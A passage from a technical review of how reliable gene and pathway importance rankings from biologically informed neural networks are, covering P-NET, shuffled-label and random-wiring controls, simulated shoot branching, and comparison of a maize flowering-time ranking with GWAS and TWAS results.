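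To combine replicates, they averaged the pathway values themselves. Because signs can flip between runs, they took one network as a reference and reversed the sign of any unit that correlated negatively with its counterpart in the reference.

da Costa Avelar and colleagues also measured agreement at the top of two rankings, which matters more to a laboratory than agreement across the whole list. Their measure goes down the first K entries of one list. At each entry that also appears in the other list's top K, it records the share of entries so far that do so. It then adds up these shares and divides by K. If the top three are P, Q, R in one network and P, R, S in another, the matches are at positions 1 and 3, and the agreement is (1 + 2/3)/3, or 0.56. A simple overlap count is easier to explain, but it needs a baseline: two random rankings of 1,000 genes share 10 of their top 100 on average.

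None of these studies repeated a clamping analysis. The closest is *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour* (2024), which uses a network whose named units stand for types of visual neuron in the fly. The study silenced each type in the model and compared the resulting changes in predicted behaviour across ten training runs, with ten untrained networks as a baseline.

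### Units that score high on any data

Repeated training runs can agree with each other and still produce a misleading ranking. In one of Fortelny and Bock's simulations, unit A received signals from two lower units and unit B from eight, and every input predicted the outcome equally well. B consistently received a higher importance weight, which is correct for the model because more of the prediction passes through B. It becomes a bias when a reader treats B's rank as a finding about biology, because the rank results from how the designer connected the network.

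Pathway databases contain many such differences. A few well-studied genes and broad processes have a large number of connections, and most have few. Esser-Skala and Fortelny used two controls to measure the effect in P-NET, and trained 51 networks for each:

- In the deterministic control, every input predicts the label perfectly. Each patient with metastatic cancer gets a mutation and extra copies of every gene, and every other patient gets none. No gene is more informative than another, so differences between units come from the wiring.
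- In the shuffled-label control, the genetic data stay as they are, but the researchers assign the labels "metastatic" and "primary" at random. The network has nothing real to learn, and its AUC on new patients is close to 0.5.

Under both controls, some units scored much higher than others, and these were largely the same units in every replicate, so averaging more networks would not have removed the differences. The scores from the real data had a correlation of 0.48 with those from shuffled labels and 0.25 with those from the deterministic inputs.

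P-NET already adjusts its scores for the number of direct connections a unit has, but this was not enough. The scores from both the real and the shuffled labels still followed two properties that depend on the whole network. One is reachability, the number of units whose signals can reach the unit along any path. The other is betweenness, which depends on how many of the shortest paths between other units run through it. A pathway with three direct inputs can still have a high score if each input gathers signals from hundreds of genes.

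The correction subtracts the background:

corrected score = mean score with real labels − mean score with shuffled labels.

Before subtracting, Esser-Skala and Fortelny applied quantile normalization, which gives every network the same set of score values and preserves only the order of the units. They report corrected scores for three genes that had looked important in P-NET. AR, the androgen receptor gene, had a strongly positive score, which fits the central role of androgen signalling in prostate cancer. MDM4's score also stayed positive, in line with laboratory experiments in the original P-NET study. TP53's score became negative, so its high raw score was no higher than expected from its position in the network.

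TP53 may still be important in metastatic prostate cancer despite this result. Normalization gives the scores in every network the same total, so the corrected scores add up to zero and some units must have negative scores, however informative the data are. Suppose units A, B and C score 5, 3 and 1 with real labels and 0.4, 0.8 and 0.1 with shuffled ones. Normalization replaces the highest score in each set with 2.9, the middle one with 1.7 and the lowest with 0.55. B then gets 1.7 − 2.9 = −1.2, even though its raw score was almost four times its background. In P-NET, the two sets of scores were on a similar scale, so the distortion was probably smaller, but a negative score still reflects a unit's position relative to the others.

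Scores from networks trained on shuffled labels may also reflect more than wiring. A network can only memorise random labels by using genes that differ between patients, and TP53 mutations are among the most common in cancer. TP53 could therefore have a high background because it varies a lot, as well as because many pathways include it. The deterministic control removes this difference by giving all genes the same pattern. If TP53 scored high with shuffled labels but not with deterministic inputs, its mutation rate would be a more likely explanation than the wiring.

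As a further test, Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained P-NET to predict metastasis in lung, breast, colorectal and prostate cancer separately. The raw scores for different cancers had correlations of 0.55 to 0.83, so an analyst would have reported much the same pathways for each cancer. After correction, the correlations were −0.02 to 0.47. They conclude that the corrected scores are more specific to each cancer, which is plausible. However, subtracting one noisy average from another lowers correlations whether or not it removes any bias, and different cancers may share real mechanisms of metastasis. To test whether noise explains the low correlations, one could split the replicates for one cancer in half and correct each half separately. If the halves agreed closely, noise would not be the explanation.

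This bias should affect the maize networks less than P-NET. Every gene's unit receives roughly twenty SNPs and feeds the same final network, so there are no hubs. Some units may still rank higher because their SNPs vary more among the lines, or because those SNPs track family relationships that affect flowering in many ways. Retraining on shuffled flowering times would measure the effect of SNP variation, but not of family relationships. Keeping the original genes and mask would isolate the effect of the network and its SNPs, while repeating the gene selection on the shuffled data would test the whole procedure. Analysts can also compute p-values from shuffled labels, but here the shuffled labels only provide a background to subtract.

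### Networks with random wiring

Both controls change the data but keep the wiring. In May 2025, Caranzano and colleagues instead kept the data and replaced the biological connections with random ones in 15 published pathway-based models, running each version 20 times. In feed-forward networks, each unit kept the same number of connections but received them from random genes or pathways.

The randomly wired version was significantly better in three models, which predict drug sensitivity, survival and cancer recurrence. The differences were small. For example, the drug model explained 80.6% of the variation with random wiring and 80.1% with the real pathways. The other 12 models showed no significant difference. P-NET, for instance, had a mean AUC of 0.899 with its real wiring and between 0.887 and 0.896 under three kinds of randomisation. For five of the faster models, the researchers also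 generated 30 different random wirings, and the results indicated that the first had not performed unusually well by chance.

A finding of "no significant difference" doesn't rule out a small benefit. In one survival model, PASNet, the AUC had a standard deviation of about 0.07 between runs, so 20 runs could well not be enough to detect an advantage of 0.02. But a benefit that small would be poor evidence that the pathway units work like real pathways.

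The two versions also identified similar inputs as important. Among the top 100 features of the recurrence model, 21 were known tumour-related features with the real pathways and 20 with random ones. The two versions' feature rankings had a correlation of 0.4 in PASNet and 0.56 in BINN, a protein-based model. In a model of Alzheimer's disease, genes already linked to the disease scored higher than others in both versions. These results show that a network can find disease genes without real pathways in its wiring, but because they concern inputs, they don't show whether the scores of the pathway units are meaningful.

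In 2020, Fortelny and Bock shuffled the connections in their T-cell network. With uncorrected importance weights, the shuffled networks highlighted known regulators of T-cell signalling about as strongly as the real one did. The real network was among the best only after they corrected for connectivity, and the shuffled networks that did as well resembled it. Finding known regulators at the top of an uncorrected ranking is therefore weak evidence, because networks with the wrong connections can produce the same result.

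The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Most of Fortelny and Bock's shuffled networks predicted worse than the real one. Selby and colleagues cite a study by Pedersen and co-workers in which random connections clearly reduced P-NET's performance, the opposite of what Caranzano and colleagues found. *Graph Structured Neural Networks for Perturbation Biology* (2024) reports that real connections improved on random ones by an average of 24% (95% confidence interval 11.4% to 40.1%). It also notes that its random networks keep the real molecules and lose only the interactions between them, so the comparison does not measure everything that biological knowledge contributes.

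Part of the disagreement probably comes from how researchers build the random version. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) examines networks wired like a real nervous system. At first their prediction error seemed much lower than that of random networks, but this advantage disappeared once both kinds started from fresh random weights. The two kinds also differed in how active their units were, until the random networks preserved each unit's number of connections. In the final comparison, the mean error was 0.5155 for the real wiring and 0.5172 for the random wiring, well within the spread between runs. A random network that differs from the real one in more than its connections can make the real wiring look better than it is.

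The self-pruning that Nordenstorm and colleagues observed does not conflict with this, because their networks kept the database connections alongside the false ones. When all the connections are random, the network has no correct ones to use and must make its predictions through the random ones.

Accurate predictions alone do not show that a network's hidden units track the pathways they are named after. Suppose a unit called "DNA repair" ranks first, but a network with random wiring predicts equally well. The random network also has a top-ranked unit, and its pathway label is meaningless. The real unit may still track DNA repair, but the predictions give no reason to think so. Even if the real wiring predicted clearly better, that would support the connections more than the values of individual units, because *The illusion of interpretability in biologically informed neural networks* showed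 that those values can be unidentifiable even when the wiring is perfectly correct.

Kontolati and colleagues' maize networks were more accurate than linear models in most cases. The gain could come from the links between SNPs and genes, the choice of SNPs, the sparse connections or the nonlinear units. To separate these, one could assign the same SNPs to the gene units at random. This would test only whether the SNPs assigned to one gene belong together, because swapping the names of two genes while each unit kept its SNPs would leave the network and all its predictions unchanged.

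### Pooling the maize networks

The maize ranking is based on 25 networks for each of the four flowering times. For each trait, Kontolati and colleagues randomly split the lines five times, using 20% for training and 80% for testing. They then divided each training set into five parts and trained five networks, holding out a different part each time. This is much better than relying on one network, but each network was fitted to only about 111 of the 693 lines.

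The 25 networks differ in their data and genes, and presumably in their starting weights, so they are not strict replicates. If a gene's score varies, an analyst cannot tell from the 25 networks alone which of these differences is responsible. The networks also provide less evidence than 25 independent ones would, since two networks from the same split share three quarters of their training lines. An analyst could separate the sources of variation by taking one network from each split and retraining it ten times with only the seed changed.

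A bigger problem is that a gene's average includes only the networks that contain the gene. A gene that appears in only one network and scores 0.9 days there would rank above a gene that averages 0.8 days across all 25. Genes are likely to be missing from some networks because the gene selection depends heavily on the data split.

Chance alone would push rarely selected genes to the top. Suppose 200 genes are equally important, each with a true score of 0.5, but 100 of them appear in one network each and the other 100 appear in all 25. Suppose also that a gene's score varies between networks with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the networks were independent, the average over 25 networks would have a standard deviation of 0.04. The highest score would then be about 1.0 among the first 100 genes and about 0.6 among the others, so the top of the combined ranking would consist almost entirely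 of genes that the selection step had chosen only once.

The imbalance may be less extreme. Kontolati and colleagues report the number of selected genes for each of the five data splits, which suggests that all five networks in a split use the same list. A gene would then appear in 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 networks. Five networks from one split are still not much better than one, because they share so much data.

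There are other ways to pool the scores. Counting a missing gene as zero penalises rare selection heavily, perhaps too heavily, since Elastic Net may have left the gene out because a neighbour with similar expression took its place. A compromise pulls each average towards a typical score m, as if the gene had also appeared in k further networks with that score:

pooled score = (sum of the gene's scores + k·m) / (number of networks with the gene + k).

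With m = 0.3 and k = 5, the two genes compare as follows:

| Pooling rule | Gene in 1 network, score 0.9 | Gene in 25 networks, mean 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over networks that contain the gene | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Count missing networks as zero | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Pull towards a typical score | 0.40 | 0.72 |

The choice of k is a judgement, and a single score can't show whether a gene is always moderately important or occasionally very important. Reporting the selection frequency next to the score would be more informative. A gene that has a high score but appears in 5 of 25 networks is an interesting candidate, but a laboratory should know that pursuing it is a bigger risk.

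Ranks should also be reported with intervals, for example by ranking the genes within each network and giving each gene's median rank and the range that covers the middle 80% of the networks. Claborne and colleagues likewise recommend checking how a molecule's rank varies over several runs before calling it important. Because the maize lists differ in length, percentiles are fairer than raw ranks. Ranking within each network also keeps networks with larger scores from dominating the average. Networks from the same split are very similar, so an analyst who wants a confidence interval should resample whole splits rather than individual networks. Five splits are too few for a precise interval.

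Anyone can count how many of the 25 released networks contain the gene zap1 and work out its rank in each. If all 25 contain it and it always ranks near the top, its second place is at least not an accident of training. If it appears in only one split, its rank depends on about 139 of the 693 lines.

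## Testing the ranking where the answer is known

Replicate networks and shuffled labels can show that a ranking is stable and specific to the data, but not that it is correct. Checking that requires a complete list of the genes that affect the outcome, which nobody has for a real trait. If an unfamiliar gene ranks highly for flowering time, its high rank could be a mistake or a discovery. In a simulation, the researcher writes the equations that turn genes into outcomes and therefore knows every cause.

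### The shoot-branching simulation

Kontolati and colleagues tested their method on simulated shoot branching, in which a dormant bud on a stem grows into a branch. The outcome is the number of days until the bud grows out, and it depends on sucrose and three kinds of hormone. The tip of the shoot makes auxin, which travels down the stem. Auxin reduces the production of cytokinins, which promote bud growth, and increases the production of strigolactones, which inhibit it. Sucrose increases cytokinins and weakens the response to strigolactones.

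The equations come from Bertheloot and co-workers, who fitted them to experimental data in 2020. Powell, Barbier and colleagues (2022), in *Investigations into the emergent properties of gene-to-phenotype networks across cycles of selection*, added genetic differences between plants. They gave each of the four substances ten positions in the genome that affect no other substance directly. In outline, the model is:

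auxin, sucrose = sums of their own genes' effects
cytokinins = function of (own genes, auxin, sucrose)
strigolactones = function of (own genes, auxin)
days to outgrowth = function of (cytokinins, strigolactones, sucrose)

Kontolati and colleagues used 1,600 genes as inputs and added 5% noise to the four substances and 10% to the outcome. Their network had one named unit per substance. They specified which genes and substances were connected, but not the equations. They trained the network on nine sample sizes from 500 to 20,000 plant lines, with five random splits of the data. With fewer than 1,600 lines, it predicted better than ridge regression (linear regression with an L2 penalty) and an ordinary fully connected network. With more data, the ordinary network matched it.

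They then compared the units with the true levels of the substances in 20,000 new lines. These results come from networks trained on 1,994 lines to predict the outcome alone:

| Substance | Absolute correlation between unit and true level | Place in the sensitivity ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Auxin | 0.88 | Third |
| Sucrose | 0.93 | Top two |
| Cytokinins | 0.87 | Top two |
| Strigolactones | 0.15 | Last |

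The three high correlations are better evidence of learning than the maize correlations. If each unit received 400 independent genes with similar effects, an untrained unit that weighted them at random would typically have a correlation of only about 0.04 with the true level.

Kontolati and colleagues attribute the low score for strigolactones to saturation, meaning that the response has levelled off, so tracking the strigolactone level accurately does little to improve the predictions. Another of their experiments supports this. When they added the correlation term to the loss, which rewards units for tracking the true levels, the strigolactone unit also correlated strongly with the true strigolactone level. Its inputs therefore contained the necessary information, but the original network made little use of it.

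The sensitivity ranking agreed with the variance structure of the simulated data. Sucrose accounted for most of the variation in the outcome, cytokinins had a steep effect, and variation in strigolactones mattered less. This is a success for the method, but a small one, because a random ranking of four items would be entirely correct about 4% of the time (1 in 24).

Auxin's third place is harder to assess. In the equations, auxin affects the bud only through cytokinins and strigolactones. If all four units carried the true levels, the final network would not need auxin's unit, and clamping it while holding the others fixed could have no effect. Auxin may have scored higher because the cytokinin unit did not fully reflect auxin's influence, so the final network relied on auxin's unit for that information. An analyst could investigate by clamping auxin in the equations, once with the other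 hormones free to respond and once with them fixed, and comparing both changes with the network's score in days. If the sizes matched, that would be much stronger evidence than a matching order.

Even the true ranking depends on the population. In Powell and colleagues' model, the time to outgrowth changes steeply at moderate levels of sucrose and strigolactones but hardly at all at extreme levels. When they simulated 30 rounds of breeding for faster outgrowth, selection mostly raised sucrose first and lowered strigolactones later. Strigolactones could therefore rank last in one population and higher in another, even though the equations are the same.

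### What made the test easy

The simulated network had four candidates to rank, all of them real causes, and was given the correct genes for each. The maize networks had about a thousand candidates, chosen by an imperfect selection step. The simulated networks in the table had 1,994 training lines for 1,600 inputs, while each maize network had about 111 lines for roughly 20,000 SNPs.

The simulation also avoided the clearest weakness of the clamping score, which can miss an effect that reverses from plant to plant because the opposite changes cancel when the analyst averages the predictions. None of the simulated effects reverses. More sucrose always speeds up outgrowth and more strigolactone always slows it down, although the size of each effect depends on the other substance.

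*The illusion of interpretability in biologically informed neural networks* shows that a network can fail to recover the pathway values even with correct wiring and noiseless data. The correlations are compatible with that result because recovery may still succeed in other cases. Shoot branching may be an easier case because each gene directly affects only one substance. If the network's connections follow the same division, no gene feeds two units, and the signal cannot easily move from one unit to another.

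The simulation also had no equivalent of zap1, the maize gene that has a high score although its unit barely tracks its expression. The only poorly matched unit in the simulation ranked last, so the simulation provides no evidence for preferring the score when it conflicts with the correlation.

### How much data a network needs

Miller, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance*, tested P-NET, the prostate cancer network, under a wider range of conditions. They simulated two classes of samples with 100 genes and gave some of the genes one or both of two kinds of signal:

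- With a linear signal, a gene's average differs between the classes. Miller and colleagues set the difference with an odds ratio. If 10% of one class has a mutation, an odds ratio of 2 means that 18% of the other class has it, and an odds ratio of 10 means 53%.
- With a nonlinear signal, a set of 20 genes rises and falls together in one class but not in the other. No single gene's average reveals this.

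They combined four strengths of each signal with two sample sizes and two types of data, and trained ten networks for each of the 64 combinations. They measured accuracy by the area under the precision–recall curve, where random guessing would score 0.50 in this test. With 10,000 samples of continuous data and no linear signal, increasing the correlation within the sets from 0 to 0.8 raised accuracy from 0.50 to 0.88. In almost every setting with 1,000 samples, a stronger nonlinear signal made no difference.

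A strong linear signal in some genes also led the network to rely less on nonlinear signals in others. With a correlation of 0.5 and 10,000 samples, P-NET's ranking recovered 80% of the genes that had only a nonlinear signal. This fell to 60% when other genes had an odds ratio of 10, although the nonlinear signal was just as strong.

This makes the maize ranking less likely to be good at finding epistasis. A flowering date carries more information than a yes-or-no label, so the sample sizes are not directly comparable, but 111 lines is very few for learning interactions among a thousand genes. Flowering time also has many additive effects that the network can learn instead. The unfamiliar genes near the top of the maize list probably rank high mostly because of their individual effects.

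In a second simulation, Miller and colleagues used real mutation data from 943 prostate cancer patients. They divided the patients into two classes at random and varied how often the gene AR was mutated in each. P-NET did best when 5% to 20% of the comparison class had the mutation. At 0.1%, it failed even with an odds ratio of 30. With about 470 patients per class, those settings give roughly 14 patients with the mutation in one class and one or none in the other. Almost all patients therefore lack the mutation, and the gene does not help classify them.

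Whenever P-NET predicted better than chance, it ranked the altered gene first. This is encouraging, though the networks had only one real cause to find among 10 or 100 genes. When there was no signal, the altered gene still ranked higher if its mutations were more common. A ranking from a network that predicts no better than chance can therefore reflect how much each gene varies, as may have happened with TP53 in the shuffled-label control.

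Miller and colleagues then added patients' inherited variants to the real tumour data. Predictions did not improve, but *BRCA2*, a gene in which inherited mutations are known to contribute to metastatic prostate cancer, rose from 388th to 78th of 4,854 genes. *BRCA2* ranked first when the network used only one set of inherited variants, although that network predicted poorly. Miller and colleagues take the rise as a sign that the extra data improved the ranking. The data may have done so, but they covered only 824 genes, all chosen for their links to cancer, which gave known cancer genes an advantage. It would help to know how far the other 823 moved.

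The real data also contradicted one of the simulation's results. In the simulation, P-NET handled rare mutations better than a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, but the random forest did better on the inherited variants alone. Miller and colleagues suggest this is because they made mutations rare in only one gene in the simulation, whereas mutations in nearly every gene are rare in the inherited data. A simulation may not predict performance on data with a different background of mutations.

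### Checking against databases and the literature

Many researchers check a ranking against what biologists already know. Gaudelet, Malod-Dognin and colleagues (2020) did this for hidden pathway units in *Unveiling new disease, pathway, and gene associations via multi-scale neural network*. They trained a network on data from 4,788 patients to predict which of 83 diseases a patient has from the activity of 9,247 genes, through 1,708 units that represent Reactome pathways.

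They scored each pair of a disease and a pathway by how strongly the disease's output responds to a small change in the pathway's unit. Their 2019 preprint defines this as the absolute value of the derivative at zero, where zero represents a healthy state. Since a single weight connects each pathway to each disease, and they take the derivative before the outputs become probabilities, the score is the size of that weight. The score doesn't account for how much the unit varies between patients, so a clamping score might have done better.

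Gaudelet and colleagues compared the scores with the disease–pathway pairs listed in the Comparative Toxicogenomics Database, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen listed pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unlisted pair, with ties counting as half. Suppose two listed pairs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three unlisted pairs score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The listed pair scores higher in five of the six comparisons, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

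Their pathway scores had an AUROC of 0.53, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. A simple baseline that scored pathways by how consistently their genes were over- or underactive in patients had an AUROC of 0.47. The network's gene scores did somewhat better, with an AUROC of 0.59 when tested against a different database.

Gaudelet and colleagues attribute the low figures partly to gaps in the databases. Gaps do lower the AUROC, because some of the pairs that count as wrong are really right. If a share q of the unlisted pairs are real, and the network scores them like the listed ones, then

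measured AUROC = (1 − q) · true AUROC + q · 0.5.

A true AUROC of 0.8 would appear as 0.53 only if 90% of the unlisted pairs were real, and a true AUROC of 0.6 only if 70% were. It seems implausible that the list is missing that many real pairs, so the low AUROC is probably due mostly to poor scores or to errors among the listed pairs.

They also searched the literature for their ten highest-scoring disease–pathway pairs, none of which were in the database, and found support for seven. For genes, the result was again seven out of ten. They took care to exclude publications that used the same data. A ranking can be poor overall and still good at the very top, so these results do not contradict the AUROC. But they are hard to interpret without knowing how often the same search would find support for a random pair:

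| Random pairs with literature support | Chance of finding support for at least 7 of 10 random pairs |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 5% |
| 60% | 38% |

Gaudelet and colleagues did not search the literature for random pairs. Such pairs could often find support too, because researchers have studied diseases such as asthma and schizophrenia extensively, and a pathway can have many genes to search for. For example, one of the unsupported pairs links autism to lactose production through a pathway with three genes. They found that a patented autism test includes one of the genes, some autistic patients have mutations in another, and the third is linked to developmental disorders. They did not count this pair among the seven, but a determined search could probably turn up similar evidence for many pathways.

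*Critical assessment in the age of AI*, an October 2026 paper on evaluating models in computational biology, is more favourable to this kind of check, arguing that consistency with prior knowledge can help researchers judge a model's reliability and usefully supplement benchmarks. That is reasonable if the check could have failed. A fair version would mix the top pairs with random pairs for the same diseases, matched on the number of genes in the pathway and the number of publications about them, and the person searching would not know which pairs were which. Ten of each would be too few, since even finding support for 7 top pairs and 2 random pairs would give a one-sided p-value of about 0.03.

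### A fairer test for the maize method

A simulation could preserve most of the difficulties of the maize data while keeping the answer known. One possible design is as follows:

1. Start with the DNA of the 693 real maize lines, so that neighbouring SNPs and related lines remain correlated.
2. Simulate the expression of 5,000 genes from nearby SNPs, with added noise. Let 200 of these genes affect flowering: 120 with simple additive effects, 40 with an optimum level, and 40 in interacting pairs. In half of the pairs, make the effects cancel on average.
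3. Run the whole maize procedure on the simulated data, including the Elastic Net and the eQTL search. This will leave out some real causes and attach some SNPs to the wrong genes.
4. In separate runs, move a further 10% or 30% of the SNPs to a neighbouring gene's unit to see how quickly the ranking deteriorates.
5. Train 25 networks for each simulated trait, as in the maize study, and rank the genes.
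6. Clamp each gene's true expression in the equations to obtain the correct score in days, both for the average plant and for individual plants.

Twenty simulated traits would require 500 networks for each level of wiring error, slightly more than Nordenstorm and colleagues trained for their whole test of false connections. A few of the traits should have no genetic causes, to show what a ranking looks like when there is nothing to find.

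A random list of 100 genes would contain four real causes on average, so the top 100 genes in the ranking should contain more than four. Networks with randomly assigned SNPs and an association study of the same data would be stricter baselines. The results should be reported separately for each type of effect, because a method that finds most of the additive genes could still miss every balanced interaction. They should also include how often a gene with no effect ranks highly because its neighbour is a real cause. If that happens often, the maize ranking should list regions of the genome rather than single genes.

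## Comparing the ranking with association studies

Most geneticists looking for the genes behind a trait start with an association study rather than a neural network. Such a study gives each variant or gene a p-value, which the maize ranking lacks. Association results exist for the same 693 maize lines, so readers can check which of the network's top genes the simpler method also finds.

### Testing one variant at a time

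A genome-wide association study (GWAS) fits a separate regression for each SNP. For maize line i, a common form is

y_i = α + β·x_i + γ₁·c_i1 + γ₂·c_i2 + γ₃·c_i3 + g_i + ε_i,

where y_i is the flowering time, x_i is the line's genotype at the SNP coded as a number, β is the effect under test and ε_i is noise. The p-value is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if β were really zero.

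The other terms correct for ancestry. Suppose half of the lines belong to an early family that flowers after 65 days on average, and half to a late family that takes 75 days. One letter at a SNP has no effect on flowering, but 80% of the early lines and 20% of the late lines carry it. Lines with the letter then average 67 days and lines without it 73, so an uncorrected regression would give the SNP an estimated effect of six days. The values c_i1 to c_i3 are principal components, which summarise the main patterns of genetic difference among the lines. The term g_i allows closely related lines to have similar flowering times.

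Torres-Rodríguez, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Population level gene expression can repeatedly link genes to functions in maize*, tested 15.7 million SNPs this way. With a threshold of p < 0.05, about 780,000 SNPs would pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 3.2 × 10⁻⁹ here. The GWAS produced only two strong signals, near zcn8 and mads69. Other researchers had confirmed the role of mads69 in flowering by disabling the gene. Such a signal points to a region rather than a single gene, because plants inherit neighbouring SNPs together and the region may contain several genes.

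### Testing one gene at a time

A transcriptome-wide association study (TWAS) replaces the SNP in the regression with a gene's expression. Torres-Rodríguez and colleagues tested 24,585 genes, again correcting for population structure. They controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported genes. The usual procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and reports the first k genes, where k is the largest number for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05·k/m. For pollen shedding in Nebraska, 14 genes passed, which corresponds to a threshold of about 2.8 × 10⁻⁵. With the Bonferroni threshold, which is 14 times stricter, 11 genes passed.

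The TWAS identified 21 genes across the four flowering-time traits, 12 of them for every trait. Earlier experiments had shown that three of the 21 alter flowering in maize, and ten others had evidence from the matching gene in rice or *Arabidopsis*. Torres-Rodríguez and colleagues describe this as roughly ten times as many genes as the GWAS found. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of TWAS, because a single DNA difference can change the expression of several genes, and the TWAS then counts each of them.

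The TWAS missed mads69. The gene was active in the leaves the researchers sampled, but its expression there did not vary with flowering time. They think they sampled the wrong tissue or growth stage.

Expression is also much harder to measure than DNA. The activity of many genes follows a daily cycle, so the team sampled the whole field in about two hours and froze the leaves immediately. Simmons (2024) reports in *Nebraska team develops technique to speed up corn gene identification* that the grant for the project was $650,000.

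Many human studies predict gene expression from nearby SNPs instead of measuring it in each participant, then test whether the prediction is associated with the trait. As *Adjusting for genetic confounders in transcriptome-wide association studies improves discovery* (2024) explains, this can flag a gene that has no effect on the trait if its SNPs are inherited together with those of a causal neighbour. In *Pervasive polygenicity of complex traits inflates false positive rates*, Liang, Nyasimi and Im (2024) found that the standard test can also give p-values that are too small, producing far too many false positives for traits with many small genetic effects, especially in large samples.

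The maize networks resemble this cheaper version more than the TWAS by Torres-Rodríguez and colleagues, because a gene's unit depends only on DNA. A ranking of these units therefore lacks the main advantage of measured expression, which usually points to a single gene.

### From genes to pathways

Neither method tests pathways directly. The usual next step is gene-set enrichment, which checks whether a list of genes contains more members of a pathway than a random list would. If N genes could have made the list, K of them belong to the pathway and the list has n genes, the probability of at least k pathway members by chance is

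P = Σ_{i≥k} C(K, i) · C(N − K, n − i) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

*Genome-Wide Association Study and Prediction of Tassel Weight of Tropical Maize Germplasm* (2024) takes the typical approach of considering pathways only after the association test. The study found 17 genes within 250,000 base pairs of the significant SNPs, then narrowed them to four candidates using Gene Ontology enrichment, known functions and similar genes in *Arabidopsis*. A network such as P-NET, by contrast, has pathway units from the start.

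The result depends heavily on the background, meaning the N genes that could have made the list. *PICARA, an Analytical Pipeline Providing Probabilistic Inference* (2012) compared its maize flowering candidates with the whole genome. That background is common, but it would suit the top of the maize ranking poorly, because the Elastic Net had already selected genes that predict flowering. Suppose a "flower development" set contains 200 of the 40,000 genes in the genome and 30 of the 1,000 candidates, and four of those 30 are in the top 100. The chance that 100 randomly drawn genes would include four or more from the set is about 0.2% if they are drawn from the whole genome and 35% if they are drawn from the candidates. Only the second figure tests the ranking, because the first mostly reflects the selection step.

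### How the methods differ

| Method | Unit of analysis | Relationships it can detect | Error control | Sample in the maize work | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GWAS | One SNP, which points to a region | Straight-line effect of that SNP | p-value, corrected for millions of tests | 693 lines | DNA data, reusable for any trait |
| TWAS | One gene's measured expression | Straight-line effect of that expression | p-value and false discovery rate | 693 lines | Expression data for every line |
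| Enrichment | A set of genes | Whatever produced the gene list | p-value that depends on the background | A gene list | Very little |
| Sensitivity ranking | One gene's unit, fed by about 20 SNPs | Curves and interactions, if the network learns them and the score does not average them out | None | About 111 lines per network | DNA and expression data, plus 25 trained networks per trait |

The smaller the sample, the stronger a gene's effect must be for an association study to detect it. To pass the Bonferroni threshold for 24,585 genes, a gene's expression has to account for about 3% of the variation in flowering time among 693 lines, but about 19% among 111 lines. A sensitivity ranking has no such threshold, so its top 100 can include genes with much weaker effects, as well as genes with no effect.

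The maize networks also have no terms for ancestry. In the example with two families, a network could use the harmless letter to tell the families apart, and the unit that receives it would score highly. However, Kontolati and colleagues found that their networks ranked lines better than a linear model did within most of the seven maize subpopulations, where differences between subpopulations cannot help. This suggests that the networks learned more than ancestry, although any particular gene could still score highly because of ancestry.

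Association studies give the direction of an effect as well as its size, while the sensitivity score discards direction. In the maize TWAS, for example, higher expression was associated with earlier flowering for five members of the zcn gene family and with later flowering for a sixth, zcn26. Losing this information may matter less than it seems, at least compared with human studies, because *High false sign rates in transcriptome-wide association studies* (Gerlach, Milind and colleagues, 2026) reports that TWAS often gets the direction of a gene's effect wrong.

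### What the maize ranking recovered

Kontolati and colleagues report that the top 100 genes in their ranking include zcn8, zap1, zmm15 and zcn14. The TWAS had flagged all four for every flowering time. The top 100 also includes candidates that the TWAS had not flagged, and the researchers suggest that some of these may take part in epistasis.

The enrichment formula gives a rough estimate of how likely this overlap is by chance. If there were 1,000 candidates, including all 21 TWAS genes, a random top 100 would contain at least four TWAS genes 15% of the time. If the data splits together produced 3,000 different candidates, this probability would fall to about 0.5%. Kontolati and colleagues name the four genes as examples, so the full overlap may be larger. Anyone with the released gene lists and networks could count it.

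The TWAS data also suggest an explanation for zap1, the second-ranked gene, whose unit barely tracks its measured expression. Torres-Rodríguez and colleagues looked for SNPs associated with the expression of each TWAS gene. For zap1, they found no significant SNPs near the gene, but they did find a signal elsewhere in the genome, about 52,000 letters from mads69. They also found signals close to mads69 for the expression of zmm15 and mads1. All three signals lay within a stretch of about 63,000 letters whose SNPs are strongly correlated.

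If the search for zap1's SNPs covered the whole genome, many of the roughly twenty SNPs that feed its unit probably come from this stretch. The zap1 unit would then carry the signal of mads69, one of the two strongest regions in the GWAS. mads69 may have no unit of its own, because its measured expression does not vary with flowering time and the Elastic Net could easily have left it out. A mads69 signal in the zap1 unit would explain both the high score and the poor correlation, since the SNPs near mads69 need explain only a small part of zap1's expression. The units for zap1, zmm15 and mads1 would also share much of their input, so importance could shift among them from one training run to the next.

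This is still a hypothesis, but it is easy to check because the mask lists the SNPs that feed zap1's unit, and their positions are known. If most of them lie near mads69, the ranking reflects a known GWAS signal but assigns it to zap1, which probably acts downstream of mads69.

zcn8 is a simpler case in one respect, because a GWAS signal lies near the gene itself. It also belongs to the same chain of genes. *Association mapping across a multitude of traits collected in diverse environments* (2022) describes how mads69 reduces the expression of ZmRap2.7, which would otherwise repress zcn8. All three genes lie at GWAS peaks. Several of the best-known genes in the maize ranking may therefore be parts of one chain rather than separate discoveries.

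### Is it epistasis?

The argument for epistasis starts from the genes in the ranking that the TWAS did not flag. But the TWAS flagged only 21 genes, so any top 100, even a random one, must include at least 79 that it did not flag.

A gene can miss the TWAS threshold simply because its effect is small. If a gene's expression has a purely additive effect that accounts for 2% of the variation in flowering time, a TWAS with 693 lines and the threshold that applied to pollen shedding in Nebraska would miss it about two times in three. Flowering time probably involves many such genes, and a network that combines a thousand of them can use effects that are individually too weak to pass a test. The Elastic Net, which is linear, had already selected every candidate as useful for prediction, so linear effects could explain all of them.

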